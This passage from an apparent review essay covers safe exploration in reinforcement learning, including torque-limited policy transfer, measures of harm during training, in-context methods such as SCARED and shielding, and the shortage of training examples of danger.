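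The guarantee needs at least one sampled model to be close to the real environment. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close, 299 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is. But each sample's chance of being close falls exponentially with the number of state variables. Each observation on the race car contained 45 numbers, and for a system with 45 state variables the formula requires about 18 billion samples even under favourable assumptions. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, and on the car they used a set of neural networks instead. The car improved on its first policy without exceeding the budget in three repetitions, but that first policy came from recordings of the real car, so someone had to drive it before the safe learning began.

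When engineers have no policy they trust, they can limit how much harm the robot is able to do. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, a robot arm starts in a new environment with weak motors and earns the right to use more force. The rule is

$$p_u\,T \le D,$$

where $p_u$ is the probability of breaking a safety rule, $T$ is the limit on the motors' torque and $D$ is the acceptable expected damage, expressed in the same units as torque. With $D = 2$ newton metres, the arm may use a torque of 2 even if it is certain to break the rule. If trials then show a violation rate of 10%, and the program allows for a rise to 20% after the next update, the limit increases to 10. The rule assumes that damage is proportional to torque. This is reasonable for an arm that bumps into a vase, but an arm that is holding something heavy can cause damage by applying too little.

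### Measuring harm during training

Researchers need a common measure to compare such methods. With Safety Gym in 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed the average cost per step over all of training. They expected that more agents would have to train in the real world because simulators would fail to capture complexities such as human behaviour.

The measure has been influential, but *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies still compare only the return and cost of the final policy. An average over training also doesn't show when the harm occurred. If two algorithms each cause 100,000 collisions in 10 million steps, both score 0.01, even if one has all its collisions in the first million steps and the other spreads them evenly over training. A hospital that planned to retire the robot after a million steps would much prefer the second.

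Safety Gym's random layouts rule out memorisation but test little else, because the training and test layouts come from the same generator. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this weakness with a chessboard. If the goals are on black squares in training and white squares in testing, every test goal is new but lies between goals the agent has already practised. Random layouts also leave the physics, sensors and kinds of hazard unchanged. A low cost in Safety Gym is therefore evidence that an agent is safe among new arrangements of familiar obstacles, but not that it is safe on a slippery floor or near a glass door.

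### Adapting without changing the weights

Moeini and colleagues built a harder test for in-context reinforcement learning, a method that learns during deployment without changing the network's parameters, or weights. The network receives a record of earlier runs in the same environment, including the rewards and costs, and uses it to choose better actions. Researchers train the network on many environments so that it learns to use such a record.

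Their method, SCARED, trains the network to keep the expected cost of every run in an environment, including the first, within a budget. It penalises only the runs that exceed the budget, and raises the penalty according to the worst of them. The network also receives the budget as an input, so the user can change it at deployment without retraining.

One test environment is a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles. The agent perceives only its own position, so it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, which incurs a cost of 1. The obstacles and the goal are mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during training and mostly near the edges during testing. The probability that a cell at distance $d$ from the centre holds an obstacle is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and to $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a cell at the centre is about seven times as likely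 to hold an obstacle as one four cells away in training, and the ratio is reversed in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions vanishes as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but they still overlap at any finite value.

A similar environment, built on the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses simulated robots that move continuously and cannot see obstacles from a distance. In all these tests, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the agent completed more runs, and nearly all runs stayed within the chosen budget. A network that imitated the learning histories of a standard safe algorithm did fairly well in the grid, but its costs did not fall in the robot environment. Another method, which did change its weights during testing, did not reduce its violations.

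These are among the few results in which safety improves in environments that deliberately differ from those in training. But the agent learns where the obstacles are by hitting them. The grid experiments allowed 1 to 10 collisions per run, which is acceptable for a robot that brushes against furniture but not for one that shares a corridor with patients. The obstacles also had the same effect in training and testing, and the agent received a reliable cost signal each time it hit one, which a real robot would need a sensor to provide.

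Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a frozen network of this kind can still exceed its cost budget in unfamiliar environments. They add a shield that predicts the future cost of each action. If the prediction exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$. For example, an action with a predicted cost of 5 when only 3 remains keeps about a seventh of its weight. After a short period of adaptation, the shield gave a higher return in four of five benchmarks, with equal or lower average cost in all five. Most of the remaining violations occurred with budgets near zero, which the most dangerous applications need.

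### Too few examples of danger

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes as ideal a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent that succeeds has few examples to teach it what an accident looks like. If one training state in 10,000 is dangerous, a network that labels every state as safe is right 99.99% of the time.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) provides direct evidence of the problem. In its experiments, agents learned from a simulated user who labelled states as safe or unsafe. With the comparison methods, the user could label only states the agent had visited. Because these agents rarely visited unsafe states in training, they did not learn to recognise them and often crashed in deployment. With the paper's own method, the user labelled hypothetical behaviour instead. The agent learned to classify every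 unsafe state in the test data correctly without visiting any unsafe states, and it avoided crashing. The experiment used only three random seeds, and outside a simulation the method would need a real person who can recognise the danger when shown it.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a related failure in a method where a separate safety policy takes over when the agent is in danger. In a cart-pole task, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control. The paper suggests that the safety policy took over too late and had had little training in those states. With one pretrained safety policy the agent made no mistakes in three repetitions, and with the worst it made more than 25. The quality of the safety policy's earlier experience of danger therefore mattered a great deal, although the policies may also have differed in other ways.

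Accidents in simulation are harmless, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that an agent could learn about danger there and then explore more conservatively in the real world. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) follows a similar plan within simulation. It first trains a network to estimate the probability of failure, then uses the estimates to restrict the agent's actions in new tasks. While learning, the agent failed substantially less often than agents using earlier methods. How the network should handle states unlike those in its training remained an open problem. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* offers a partial answer by training the network to overestimate the probability of failure, so its errors are more likely to be false alarms.

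Training on simulated hazards seems to help policies handle the same hazards in reality. The wheeled-legged robot that retreated from collapsing ground had practised on such ground in its simulator. But someone has to think of a hazard before it can be simulated. This training also works less well when the simulator is learned from safe behaviour, as with Singh's recording of a walking robot that never fell. SOOPER's learned model has the same limitation, because the agent avoids accidents while collecting its data.

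An agent doesn't need examples of danger if it treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous, as SafeMDP and SOOPER do in different ways. But like a novelty detector, it then misses any hazard that doesn't change its sensor readings.
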